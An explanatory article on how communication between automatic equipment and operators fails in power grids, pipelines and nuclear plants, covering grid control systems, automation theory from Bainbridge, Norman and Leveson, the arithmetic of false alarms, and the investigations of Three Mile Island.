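# Human-machine communication failures in the control of power grids, nuclear plants and other infrastructure

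## How a control room learns what is happening and acts on it

Automatic equipment and a few people jointly control power grids, nuclear plants, pipelines and railways. Sensors take measurements, protective devices switch equipment off without human action, and computers send the readings to a control room, where operators watch screens, respond to alarms, talk on the telephone and send commands. The operators cannot see the valve or switch they are working on from their desks, so they depend on the readings. The automatic equipment, in turn, depends on the settings and commands that people give it.

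A human-machine communication failure happens when an automatic system and its operators do not share information that one of them needs to act correctly, or share it too late or in an unusable form. Such failures contributed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2003 North American blackout. They can arise at any point between a piece of equipment and the person in charge of it.

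### The equipment and the people

In an electricity grid, the protection system is closest to the wires. It detects a fault, such as a tree touching a line, and cuts off the affected section. The *2023 Energy Primer* (2024), an introduction to the industry by the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, lists the system's components. Measuring transformers turn the large currents and voltages on a line into small signals. Protection relays detect a fault in those signals and open ("trip") a circuit breaker, a heavy switch. Batteries keep the system working if the local supply fails, and communication channels let the relay at one end of a line use measurements from the other end.

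Engineers distinguish protection from control. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, describes control systems in its guide *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010) as those that adjust voltages and line loadings to keep them within limits.

Readings reach the control room through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system that collects readings from remote equipment and sends commands to it. At each substation, the yard where lines, transformers and breakers meet, a remote terminal unit gathers the local measurements and transmits them. The readings come every two to four seconds, according to Giri's *Real-Time Grid Management*. They carry no time stamps, arrive after varying delays and contain errors of unknown size.

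The energy management system (EMS) is software that combines SCADA data, alarms and network calculations into a usable picture of the grid. Its state estimator fits the readings to a model of the network and computes the most likely present state of the whole grid, including substations that SCADA does not measure. Contingency analysis uses that estimate to calculate what would happen if the grid lost a line, transformer or generator, testing one loss at a time. Grid engineers need these results because of the N-1 rule, which requires that the grid always be able to lose its most important generator or line without endangering the rest. The alarm system alerts operators when a reading passes a limit. According to Giri, automatic generation control, which raises and lowers the output of power plants to follow demand, is the only EMS program that acts on equipment without a person in between.

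People take most other actions. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes a mid-sized control room with a shift supervisor and two operators facing a wall-sized diagram of the network. In the United States, operators generally come from line and substation crews or from naval reactors, and they tend to distrust new tools until the tools prove consistent. North America has about 180 transmission operators, the organisations that run the high-voltage lines of one area. Eighteen reliability coordinators watch whole regions and can give the transmission operators orders. Control rooms exchange readings over dedicated data links because trouble in one network soon spreads to the next.

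Pipelines have a similar loop. *Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) in Liquid Pipelines* (2005), a study by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes controllers who monitor sensor data from remote sites and send commands to valves and pumps. A nuclear plant's control room is on site, and much of its information comes from indicator lights for individual valves and breakers. An automatic protection system shuts the reactor down when a measured value passes its limit, and the operators then have to keep the fuel cool.

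### What happens when a circuit breaker opens

Suppose a branch touches a high-voltage line on a hot afternoon. The relay detects the fault in about two cycles of the alternating current, and the breaker interrupts the current in roughly two more, according to the example figures in NERC's *Protection System Reliability* (2009). The relay often recloses the breaker after a preset delay, since many faults clear themselves. If the branch is still there, the relay opens the breaker again and leaves the line out of service, all without any action by the control room.

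Operators often learn that a breaker is open from a small auxiliary contact linked to the breaker's mechanism, which moves with the main contacts unless something has broken. A breaker has a set of main contacts for each of the three phases of the supply, and one set can stick. NERC's *Verification of Apparatus State within Switching Procedures*, published in July 2010, describes this happening at a generating station. Staff preparing for an outage opened a 230-kilovolt breaker, but one phase stayed closed while the auxiliary contact indicated "open". They then operated a disconnect switch, which is not designed to interrupt a live circuit. The resulting fault tripped six transmission lines and three generators.

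The reading travels from the substation over fibre, microwave or some other link, any of which can fail. In one case in NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide*, a transmission owner had moved circuits from its microwave path to its fibre path for planned work when the fibre failed, and it lost monitoring and control of several substations for eleven and a half hours. A partial failure is harder to notice than a complete one. In another of the guide's cases, a pair of firewalls switched over incompletely, and data from other control centres arrived intermittently until the staff moved to a backup site.

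In the control room, the symbol for the breaker should change and an alarm should appear. The accuracy of the whole display depends on the programs behind it. Hatch (2022), in *NERC Lessons Learned*, reports that after one utility loaded a new network model, a software fault let the state estimator keep producing solutions from power readings that had stopped updating. The utility later added alerts for analogue values that had not updated for 15 minutes and switch positions that had not updated for an hour.

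PJM, which runs the grid in part of the eastern United States, describes a contrasting incident in *NERC Lessons Learned* (2020). An indexing error in a backup data feed reversed the indicated position of hundreds of devices in neighbouring networks, and the state estimator could not find a solution. According to NERC's *Loss of State Estimator due to Contradicting Information from Dual ICCP Clusters* (2020), the utility telephoned its reliability coordinator, asked it to watch for dangerous contingencies, and used a simpler calculation in the meantime. No transmission equipment was damaged. This fault was more dramatic than the first but probably less dangerous, because the operators knew about it.

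Badly configured alarms can keep operators from learning promptly that a monitoring function has failed. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) mentions several Canadian reliability coordinators where this happened.

Even when the reading and the alarm are both correct, the operator still has to work out what they mean. Specialists call this situation awareness, a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Anderson and colleagues give an example from a synthetic network used for training. Three parallel lines connect two substations, but one is out of service and the other two each carry about 70 percent of their limit. An operator can reason that if either of them trips, the last line will have to carry 140 percent and will trip as well, which may start a cascade. Contingency analysis puts the overload at 34.8 percent,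 close to the mental estimate of 40. The operator then shifts power elsewhere before anything else fails.

Both the mental estimate and the computed one start from the indicated positions of the breakers, so a wrong indication can make both wrong. Experienced operators therefore check indications against each other. In the rule of thumb that Anderson and colleagues describe, an operator notices that a line carries no power, infers that its breaker is open, and then asks, "is it actually open?"

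The operator can then send a command through SCADA or telephone a field crew, who drive out and turn a crank. *Failure of Class 1E Safety-Related Switchgear Circuit Breakers to Close on Demand*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission analysis of breakers in nuclear plants, lists errors at this step, such as an operator responding to the wrong light or a worker misunderstanding the order and closing a different breaker. Software can also send wrong commands. NERC's guide describes a utility where automatic generation control sent invalid settings to the power plants after a routine model update.

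Confirmation usually comes back by the same route as the first reading, so if the auxiliary contact is faulty, the confirmation will be false too. That is why, after the case of the stuck phase, NERC advised staff to check all three phases by eye or with a voltage-sensing device.

Sometimes a control room learns of a problem from another control room. NERC's *Back Office EMS Support Tools Impact Real-Time Situational Awareness* (2018) describes a study in a utility's back office that accidentally disabled half of the lists used for live contingency analysis. The utility discovered this only when its reliability coordinator called about a particular contingency.

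NERC publishes these lessons because something went wrong, so they show that each link can fail but not how often it does.

### Milliseconds for relays, minutes for people

| Action | Carried out by | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing a fault, no deliberate delay | Relay and breaker | 4 cycles, about 0.07 seconds at 60 Hz | NERC |
| Clearing a fault, with a deliberate delay | Relay and breaker | 22 cycles, about 0.37 seconds | NERC |
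| Collecting new readings | SCADA | Every 2–4 seconds | Giri |
| Adjusting power plants to demand | Automatic generation control | Every 4–10 seconds | Giri |
| Estimating the state of the grid | State estimator | Every 10–30 seconds | Giri |
| Assessing whether the grid is secure | Operators, with EMS programs | At least every 30 minutes; in practice every 5 | Anderson and colleagues |
| Correcting a breach of the limits that guard against cascades | Operators | Usually within 15 minutes | Anderson and colleagues |

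SCADA readings may be four seconds apart, and a relay and breaker could clear a fault in one-sixtieth of that time, too fast for an operator to take part. The N-1 rule is a response to this mismatch. As FERC explains, a line or generator may trip at any moment, so operators have to run the grid preventively and arrange the flows beforehand.

After one line trips, the time operators have to respond varies widely. Some lines have emergency ratings that allow a heavier load for two or four hours, which is plenty of time to make a telephone call and change generation. But if the extra load exceeds another relay's setting, the next line may trip before anyone has read the alarm about the first.

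### Five types of failure

It helps to sort human-machine communication failures by what went missing between the equipment and the operators. The examples here are invented.

- **False status**: a display shows a command or an outdated reading as if it were the present state of the equipment. The screen lists a pump as running because the start command went out, but the motor never turned.
- **Silent loss**: a monitoring tool stops working without any notice to its users. A pipeline's leak-detection program crashes at noon, and its panel stays green all afternoon.
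- **Alarm overload**: so many alarms arrive, or so many false ones, that operators cannot pick out the one that matters. Lightning sets off 400 alarms in two minutes, and number 212 is the overheating transformer.
- **Unknown automatic behaviour**: equipment acts by settings or logic that the operators do not know or cannot see. An operator moves power onto a line, unaware that a technician lowered its relay's trip setting last year.
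- **Too little time**: the information arrives, but automatic events outrun any manual response. A correct alarm appears, and three seconds later the neighbouring line trips.

One event can belong to more than one type. When the state estimator kept solving with frozen readings, the failure was both a false status, because old values were presented as current, and a silent loss, because a tool had stopped working correctly and its users had no warning.

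Events that leave operators too little time to respond are a borderline case. They fit the wording of the definition, since the operators did not have the information in time, but once the sequence had begun, a clearer screen or a better alarm would not have saved the line. The remedies are wider safety margins or more automatic protection, so counting such events as evidence for better displays overstates the case. Often, though, operators could have acted minutes or hours earlier, and if they lacked information then, the event also belongs under one of the other headings.

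Much of the trouble in control rooms falls outside the definition, which covers equipment failure only where it shaped the information passing between the machine and its operators. Hatch describes a cloudburst that flooded a basement full of relays and cost a transmission station two circuits and six generators. This doesn't count, because nothing in the account suggests that a false or missing indication made it worse. The stuck breaker phase at the generating station counts because staff acted on the auxiliary contact's indication.

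People can also give machines faulty information. In another of Hatch's cases, a crew replaced the signal from a failing voltage sensor with a wire from a healthy one nearby. The wire made the voltage appear to match on both sides of an open breaker, and the relays closed breakers onto a permanent fault several times in quick succession. This was a human-machine communication failure. NERC investigated another failure, in which a breaker's faulty position contact kept an automatic backup scheme from operating. That evidence alone doesn't make it a human-machine communication failure, because the misleading signal went from one device to another and no operator was relying on it.

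The same test applies to sabotage and to misunderstandings between people. Sabotage is a communication failure when an intruder feeds false readings to the control room, but not when the intruder only cuts a power line. If a worker mishears a telephone order and closes the wrong breaker, the error is between two people. It becomes a human-machine failure if the screen then shows the intended breaker as closed.

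## Theories of why automation leaves its operators uninformed

Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to people. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined how this affects operators. Later writers mostly agreed that operators of highly automated plants know too little when trouble starts, but disagreed about why. Operators may have too little to do, or the equipment may give them too little information. These explanations lead to different control room designs.

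### The work that automation leaves behind

After automation, an operator must check that the automatic system is working and take over when it isn't. Bainbridge argued that both jobs are harder than they look.

Taking over from an automatic controller requires practice. Experienced process operators can move a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while novices overshoot and the output swings around the target. The skill fades without use, so an operator who has spent years monitoring the controller may have become a novice again. That operator takes over just when the plant is malfunctioning, and can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own last correction.

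They also lack the background that an operator in direct control builds up over time by remembering the results of earlier predictions and decisions. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes early to get a feel for the process. The grid operator with the three parallel lines can foresee the overload in seconds only if they already know that one line is out of service. Someone who starts paying attention when the alarm sounds has to find that out first.

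Vigilance experiments reported in 1950 found that even motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. If a computer makes the decisions because it is faster than a person and weighs more variables, the operator cannot check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

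Automatic control can hide a fault. A controller that holds a tank's temperature steady will compensate for a failing heater, so the temperature trace stays flat until the controller reaches its limit.

Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. So the most reliable systems, where people hardly ever intervene, may need the most spending on training. Bainbridge also found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the point to the whole discipline of human factors, arguing that its practitioners treat human variability as a liability even though their training, procedures and designs work only because people adapt.

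Much of Bainbridge's case is based on reasoning rather than measurement. The vigilance result applies better to a quiet plant than to a busy grid control room. The review also includes a mixed finding by Ephrath and Young that people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator, so taking work away from an overloaded person can help.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested the idea that operators lose track of a system when automation runs it. An operator is "out of the loop" when automatic equipment does the work and the operator only watches. Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, and then made the program fail. Lower situation awareness accompanied slower decisions after the failure,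 and people who had kept more control lost less awareness. Complacency, changed feedback and a shift from active to passive thinking were all possible causes, but the results pointed to passive thinking as the most likely. This supports Bainbridge, though a single navigation task differs from running a plant that operators have known for years.

### Feedback and the silent autopilot

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) agreed that automation can leave operators uninformed, but he attributed this to missing feedback rather than to automation itself. He took his examples from aviation because that industry documents its accidents best.

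In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot countered the pull to the right until it could correct no further. The aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew regained control. In another incident a fuel leak unbalanced an airliner, and again the autopilot compensated. The crew found out because the second officer happened to notice a puzzling fuel reading and mentioned it, and the captain then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right.

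Norman asked the reader to imagine that the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. For the captain, the flying would be automated either way. But the first officer would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more, which would have prompted the crew to look for the cause. A third case involved no automation. A commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated, perhaps dead, during the approach. He did not answer the first officer's callouts, but he rarely did, so the silence raised no suspicion.

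The Cape Cod crash shows that people can lose track of what is happening even when automation is not at fault, though it doesn't show that automation is harmless. It also weakens the comparison with the talkative first officer, because human colleagues fall silent too. In a United Airlines simulator study that Norman cites, captains feigned a subtle incapacitation, and 25 percent of the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

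The fuel leak shows that feedback can be present without being usable. The autopilot physically turns the pilots' own control wheel, so the evidence was in front of the crew the whole time. When Norman joined an informal re-enactment in a 727 simulator, the second officer again missed the position of the wheel, despite having read the report of the original incident.

Norman argued that designers neglect feedback because the automation itself doesn't need it. A designer asked to build a controller has finished when the controller works. His remedy was to make automatic systems either less or more intelligent, since current ones could take over routine work but could not comment on it as a colleague would. A warning for one known problem, such as an autopilot that is correcting more than usual, is easy to program. Norman conceded that nobody knew how to provide such warnings for problems nobody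 had foreseen, and that ordinary alarms, each with a single fixed threshold, were a poor substitute.

### Equipment that changes its own mode

Sometimes operators have good information about the plant but too little about the automation. *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (Sarter and Woods, 1995) examines equipment with many modes, which are settings that change what the same input does. A mode error is an action that would be right in another mode. Early devices changed mode only when someone switched them. Newer ones may also change mode when they reach a target or when a protective limit applies, so operators have to keep track of changes that nobody ordered.

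Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, gives the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore as an example. One pilot had switched off his flight director, an instrument that gives steering guidance, and wrongly assumed that the other would do the same. As a result, selecting a lower altitude put the aircraft into a mode called open descent, and the automatic throttle no longer held the speed. The aircraft came down short of the runway.

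Sarter and Woods also had twenty airline pilots fly a simulated mission with awkward events in it. When the pilots had to abort a takeoff, 65 percent did not realise that the automatic throttle was still controlling thrust, and only four handled the automation entirely correctly. A few could describe the settings properly afterwards but had not used that knowledge during the simulation, so better displays alone would not have helped them.

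Infrastructure equipment also has modes. A pump may be under local or remote control, and a relay may or may not reclose its breaker after a fault. Findings from cockpits don't necessarily apply to infrastructure, but a grid operator is probably less able than a pilot to tell which mode is active. The pilot has an indicator somewhere on the panel, while a relay's settings may not appear in the control room at all.

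### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, provides a framework that can hold all of these arguments. Traditional safety analysis looks for a chain of broken parts and human errors. Leveson treats safety as a control problem, in which an accident happens when nothing keeps the system within safe limits. A controller, human or automatic, needs four things:

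1. a goal, such as keeping a line's load below its limit;
2. a means of acting on the system;
3. a process model, the controller's picture of the system's present state and of how that state can change;
4. feedback, to keep the picture up to date.

An operator's process model includes the whole plant, while a thermostat's may be one number. An operator who supervises automatic equipment also needs a model of what that equipment will do. Either of the operator's models can be wrong from the beginning because of poor training or design, or become wrong later when feedback is missing, false or late. An automatic controller's process model can also be wrong, and the rewired voltage sensor caused the relays to act on a false one.

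The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, shows how these problems can combine. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) analyses the accident loop by loop. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. The catalyst's composition had changed over the years, and nobody had repeated the tests. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hot spots that formed. The displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising, so the operators thought the reactor was starting too slowly and added heat. Then a high liquid level in a neighbouring vessel triggered an automatic protection that closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare. This trapped the gas, the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could handle, and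 the reactor exploded.

According to Leveson, the protective devices all worked as designed. A display of the heating rate might have made the operators doubt what they were doing, but it could not have shown that the catalyst had changed. The false belief that it was unchanged had spread from person to person.

The five types of failure each damage a different part of the loop:

| Failure type | What goes wrong in the loop | Effect on the operator's process model |
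|---|---|---|
| False status | Feedback has the wrong content | It puts the equipment in a state it isn't in |
| Silent loss | Feedback stops, with no sign that it has stopped | It stays at the last good reading while the plant changes |
| Alarm overload | Feedback arrives in a form operators cannot sort or believe | It lacks the fact that matters |
| Unknown automatic behaviour | The model of the automation is wrong, even if every reading is right | It predicts the wrong next state |
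| Too little time | Feedback lags behind the process | It describes a state that has already passed |

More accurate readings would correct false status information, but they would not help an operator who does not know how the automation will behave. That operator needs to see the automation's settings or learn them in advance. Too little time also leaves the operator unable to act.

Researchers have begun to apply the same loop to AI. In *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, Schrills and Franke (2026) describe a person and an AI system as coupled control loops. They argue that the old difficulties keep the same structure but become worse, because the AI system works from a state it has computed through layers the user cannot easily follow. They say the framework still needs validation.

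### Why alarms for rare events are hard to believe

Operators can have reason to doubt an alarm even when the detector is good. Suppose a device checks a pipeline or a power line at regular intervals. Let *p* be the probability that a real event is under way at a given check, *h* the detection rate (the probability that the alarm sounds if there is an event), and *f* the false-alarm rate (the probability that it sounds if there is none). Correct alarms make up a share *hp* of all checks, and false ones a share *f*(1 − *p*). The chance that a given alarm is true is therefore

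*hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If *p* = 0.001, *h* = 0.99 and *f* = 0.02, then 100,000 checks include 100 real events, and the device catches 99 of them. It also sounds falsely in 2 percent of the other 99,900 checks, which is 1,998 times. Only 99 of the 2,097 alarms, or about 5 percent, are true. The device is right in 98 percent of checks, but most of its alarms are false because real events are so rare.

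For half the alarms to be true, *f* would have to fall to about 0.001, a twentieth of its starting value. A designer can get there by raising the threshold at which the alarm sounds, but then some real events fall below the threshold as well. A standard simplification gives an idea of the price. It assumes that the measured quantity follows a bell curve in normal conditions and another of the same width, shifted upwards, during an event. The same detector then performs as follows at three thresholds:

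| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms in 100,000 checks | Real events missed, out of 100 | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99% | 1,998 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.2% | 93% | 200 | 7 | 32% |
| 0.02% | 80% | 20 | 20 | 80% |

Operators would find the third version far more believable, but it misses one event in five. Making the alarm more believable without missing so many events requires better evidence. If two detectors with independent errors each had the original rates and the alarm sounded only when both detected an event, 71 percent of alarms would be true and about 2 events in 100 would go undetected. Real detectors often share a sensor, a data link or a network model, which makes their errors correlated and reduces the gain.

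*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes the cry-wolf effect, in which people who hear many false alarms start to ignore the true ones. Ignoring alarms isn't always rational. If about 5 percent of alarms are true, investigating is still worthwhile when the loss avoided is more than about 21 times the cost of a look, as it usually would be for a pipeline rupture. But an operator who has investigated forty false leak alarms in a row doesn't redo this calculation for each new one. False alarms also limit one of Bainbridge's remedies, "alarms on alarms", because monitoring failures are rare too and each added alarm produces false alarms of its own.

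### Less automation or better feedback

Bainbridge and Norman agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Bainbridge also asked for better displays, wanted automatic systems to make their failures obvious, and thought computers should make decisions at a pace and by methods that the operator could follow. Norman, writing later about self-driving cars, summarized Bainbridge's paper as a warning that automation is most dangerous when it is mostly complete, because the people supervising it become complacent.

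The central question is whether a good display is enough to keep operators informed when they have nothing to do. Bainbridge doubted it, because operators will not watch a screen for a failure that almost never happens. She also wondered whether they would learn much about the plant from information that is too easy to absorb. Norman would answer that feedback should work like a colleague's remark and reach people who aren't watching for it.

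The argument for less automation concerns slower work, such as shifting power between lines over several minutes. Work as fast as a relay's has to be automated. Bainbridge agreed that very fast failures need a reliable automatic response, and added that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant.

An experiment could separate the two views by varying the amount of automation and the quality of feedback independently. If Norman is right, people who supervise a highly automated process with good feedback should take over about as well as people who have been running it by hand. If they are slower, and people who keep some of the decisions do better with the same display, then passive thinking is causing the problem and better feedback would only partly fix it. Experimenters have compared degrees of automation since at least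 *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), but a laboratory session is too short to settle Bainbridge's claim about skill, which concerns years without practice. Evidence against that claim would have to come from plants, by showing that operators who had never run one by hand coped with emergencies as well as those who had.

If Sarter and Woods are right, surprises should occur mostly around mode changes that operators did not command. Their explanation would be weaker if commanded changes caused just as many surprises.

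Leveson's theory is harder to test. An investigator can describe any accident afterwards as inadequate control, even a pipe that rusted through, so no single accident can refute it. The narrower claim, that accidents in complex systems most often come from a mismatch between what controllers believe and the system's actual state, can be tested. It would be weakened if investigators often found operators who understood the situation and had enough time but still acted wrongly, or equipment that broke without anyone being misinformed. The cloudburst that flooded a basement full of relays seems to be an accident of the second kind, so whether the claim holds depends on how common such accidents are.

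## What investigations of nuclear accidents found

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, is a fair test of Leveson's claim that accidents in complex systems usually come from a mismatch between what controllers believe and the system's actual state. On 28 March 1979 a small valve stuck open, and cooling water began to escape from the reactor. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace it, but the operators shut off most of this supply because they thought the reactor had too much water. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the core would not have been damaged if they had left the pumps running, even with the valve stuck open.

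### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

In this type of reactor, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to the steam generators. There it boils a separate supply of water, the feedwater, into steam that drives the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, with water at the bottom and a cushion of steam at the top, regulates the pressure in the reactor's own circuit. A relief valve on top of the tank opens when the pressure gets too high. If it sticks open, operators can shut a second valve on the same line, the block valve.

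Shortly after 4 a.m. the pumps supplying feedwater to the plant's second reactor stopped. The turbine shut down, the cooling water heated up and expanded, and the relief valve opened. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction, though radioactive decay went on producing heat. Up to this point the plant behaved normally. At 13 seconds the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open.

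The control panel had one red light for this valve. The light came on when the control system sent the signal to open the valve and went out when the signal stopped. It went out on schedule, so the operators thought the valve had closed. This was a false status, because the light showed the command and the operators read it as the valve's position. The light had been added after the valve first stuck open at this reactor, a year earlier.

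The operators missed a second indication. Emergency feedwater pumps started automatically, but two closed valves further along the pipes kept the water from reaching the steam generators. Each valve had an indicator light. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. They found and opened the valves after eight minutes. The delay had no significant effect on the outcome, according to the President's Commission, but it distracted them while they were trying to understand the main problem.

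Two minutes into the accident, low pressure triggered the emergency pumps, which push about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor circuit. The water level in the pressurizer was already rising. The operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, or "go solid", because the pressure is hard to control without a cushion of steam. About two and a half minutes later, one operator, Edward Frederick, shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

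The pressurizer level reading was correct, but the operators used it to judge how much water was in the reactor, which no instrument measured directly. This works in most leaks because the whole circuit loses water and the pressurizer level falls with it. This leak, however, was at the top of the pressurizer. Pressure fell until, at about five and a half minutes, the water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer. The level therefore rose as the reactor lost water, and the operators responded by draining more water from the circuit.

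Other evidence of the leak reached the control room during the next hour:

| Time | Indication | What was happening | How the operators took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | The pipe below the relief valve was hot, reaching 285°F | Coolant was escaping through the valve | Heat left over from the valve's brief opening, on top of a known small leak |
| 4:11 | An alarm for high water in the sump of the reactor building | Escaped coolant was collecting there | Water from an unknown source |
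| 4:20 | The neutron count was above normal | Steam was replacing water in the core | They did not recognise the sign |
| Soon after 5:00 | The main coolant pumps vibrated severely | The pumps were moving steam as well as water | A danger to the pumps, which they switched off by 5:41 |

The hot pipe was probably the best clue. A written procedure required operators to close the block valve if the pipe exceeded 130°F, but the pipe had been hotter than that for weeks because a valve leaked slightly, and the block valve had stayed open. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered log readings of about 198°F. Because the pipe was always hot, a high reading did little to distinguish a leaking valve from an open one. The reading during the accident was higher than usual, but nobody had told the operators what temperature to expect after the valve opened or how fast the pipe should cool.

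The operators also suspected that the water in the sump came from a leak in one of the two steam generators, and after about 87 minutes they isolated that generator. The pressure in the reactor building dropped slightly, which appeared to confirm their theory.

More than 100 alarms sounded in the first minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, one of the two control room operators, later testified, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The computer printer that logged the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind and jammed at one point, losing some of the record. Several instruments went off scale, and some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the plant,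 recognised during design that too many alarms would be dangerous but never resolved the problem.

This was alarm overload, but it is hard to say how much harm it did. By the end of the first hour the operators knew about the low pressure, the flooded sump and the hot pipe. They had most of the important facts but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Fewer alarms might have given them more time to think, but the President's Commission does not identify a decisive alarm that they missed among the others.

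The crew closed the block valve at 6:22, after 2 hours and 22 minutes. It is still unclear who thought of it. A representative of the reactor's supplier asked about the valve on a conference call shortly after six. Frederick testified once that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing it, and another time that the crew could think of nothing else to try. Another hour passed before anyone turned the emergency pumps back up. By then as much as two-thirds of the core had been out of the water, and about 90 percent of the fuel rods had failed. The reactor building held back most of the radioactivity, and the President's Commission expected no detectable increase in cancer among the public.

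### An evaluation of the control room

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) hired the Essex Corporation, a human-factors firm, to find out how far the control room had caused the operators' errors. *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 1980) reconstructed the first 150 minutes of the accident from interviews and records. The team built a full-size mock-up of the control room from 280 photographs mounted on foam boards, and the crew who had been on duty walked through their actions in it. The team also scored the panels against an Army checklist for equipment design and visited two plants of the same generation, Oconee in South Carolina and Calvert Cliffs in Maryland.

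Investigators found that the light for the relief valve conflicted with a US military design standard, which barred designers from using an unlit lamp to indicate a satisfactory condition and required displays to show the state of the equipment rather than the operation of a control. A burnt-out bulb would have looked the same as the indication for a closed valve, and the operators had no way to test the lamp. The standard was already published, but nobody had applied it to the plant.

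The pressurizer panel failed 48 of the 50 checklist items for displays that applied to it, 35 of 43 for controls and 23 of 27 for labels. These counts give every item equal weight, so they say little about which faults mattered during the accident. The layout findings are easier to connect to it:

- The readings for the tank that collected water from the relief valve were outside the main operating area. The procedure for a stuck relief valve listed them among the main symptoms. An operator who walked over to look found no record of past values, and so no trend.
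- The gauge for emergency water flow was about 12 feet from the controls for that flow, too far away to read accurately.
- The vibration gauges for the main coolant pumps were 7 feet above the floor and about 20 feet from the pump controls.
- The order of the controls for the two steam generators changed from one row to the next.

This last fault may have caused an operator error. At about 94 minutes, an operator increased the feedwater to the steam generator that the crew had just isolated, while the one still in use boiled dry. Malone and colleagues argue that the operator meant to feed the active one but used the wrong control. That is plausible, but it is an inference from the layout.

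The comparison with the other two plants gave a more mixed result:

| Feature | Three Mile Island | Oconee | Calvert Cliffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays hidden from a short operator at the main console | 503 | 2 | 0 |
| Upright meters above a short operator's eye level | 115 | 1 | 75 |
| Different meanings of a red light | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Labels that operators had added or changed, per 100 components | 43 | 34 | 65 |

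Three Mile Island was clearly the worst on visibility, while Calvert Cliffs had the most improvised labels. All three plants used one colour for several meanings. A green light could mean that a valve was closed, blocking flow, or that a circuit breaker was open, blocking current. The comparison shows that designers of the late 1960s could build a better control room, but not that a crew at Oconee would have found the leak sooner, since neither of the other plants had the same accident.

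A human-factors firm also had some incentive to find that human factors mattered. But the counts and distances are easy to check, and the President's Commission reached the same judgement about the relief valve light.

### The dispute over operator error

Investigators agreed far more about the events than about the blame. The NRC's own inspection office implied that the operators were at fault for not following procedures, according to a memo that Malone and colleagues cite. The President's Commission described inappropriate operator action as "the major factor that turned this incident into a serious accident", but wrote that the explanation "operator error" did not address the fundamental causes. It found those in poor training, confusing procedures, lessons that never reached the operators, and the design of the control room.

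The first statement is about how a small leak led to a damaged core, which happened because people cut the water supply, and the second is about why trained people would do that. The President's Commission went further and called an accident like this one "eventually inevitable" given the deficiencies. It noted that a 1974 federal risk study had already found small leaks much more likely than the large pipe breaks that designers prepared for. By that study's figures, the country should have expected such an accident within the 400 reactor-years it had accumulated.

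The emphasis on large breaks had also shaped the operators' job. Engineers automated the response to large breaks, which has to come within seconds, but left small breaks, which develop slowly, to control room operators who had not been prepared for them. This case closely fits the argument Bainbridge published four years later about the work that automation leaves to people.

Malone and colleagues went further than the President's Commission in clearing the crew. They looked for signs of fatigue, disorientation or weak reasoning and found none. Zewe had scored highest of all the plant's operators in the latest requalification exam, and the two control room operators were in the upper half. The training programme met all government standards, but only 5 percent of it took place on a simulator. The emergency procedure for a leak described pressure and pressurizer level falling together. The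 operators saw pressure falling while the level rose, a combination that none of their procedures covered.

The investigators concluded that the errors came from design, procedures and training, and they reserved the term "real human error" for faults in the operator. This distinction is a problem because it attributes almost no errors to the operator. The investigators concede that the crew lacked the skill and knowledge to diagnose the leak, but count this as a failure of training, and any gap in knowledge could be classified the same way. The one exception they allow is the closed feedwater valves, which somebody must have shut and failed to report.

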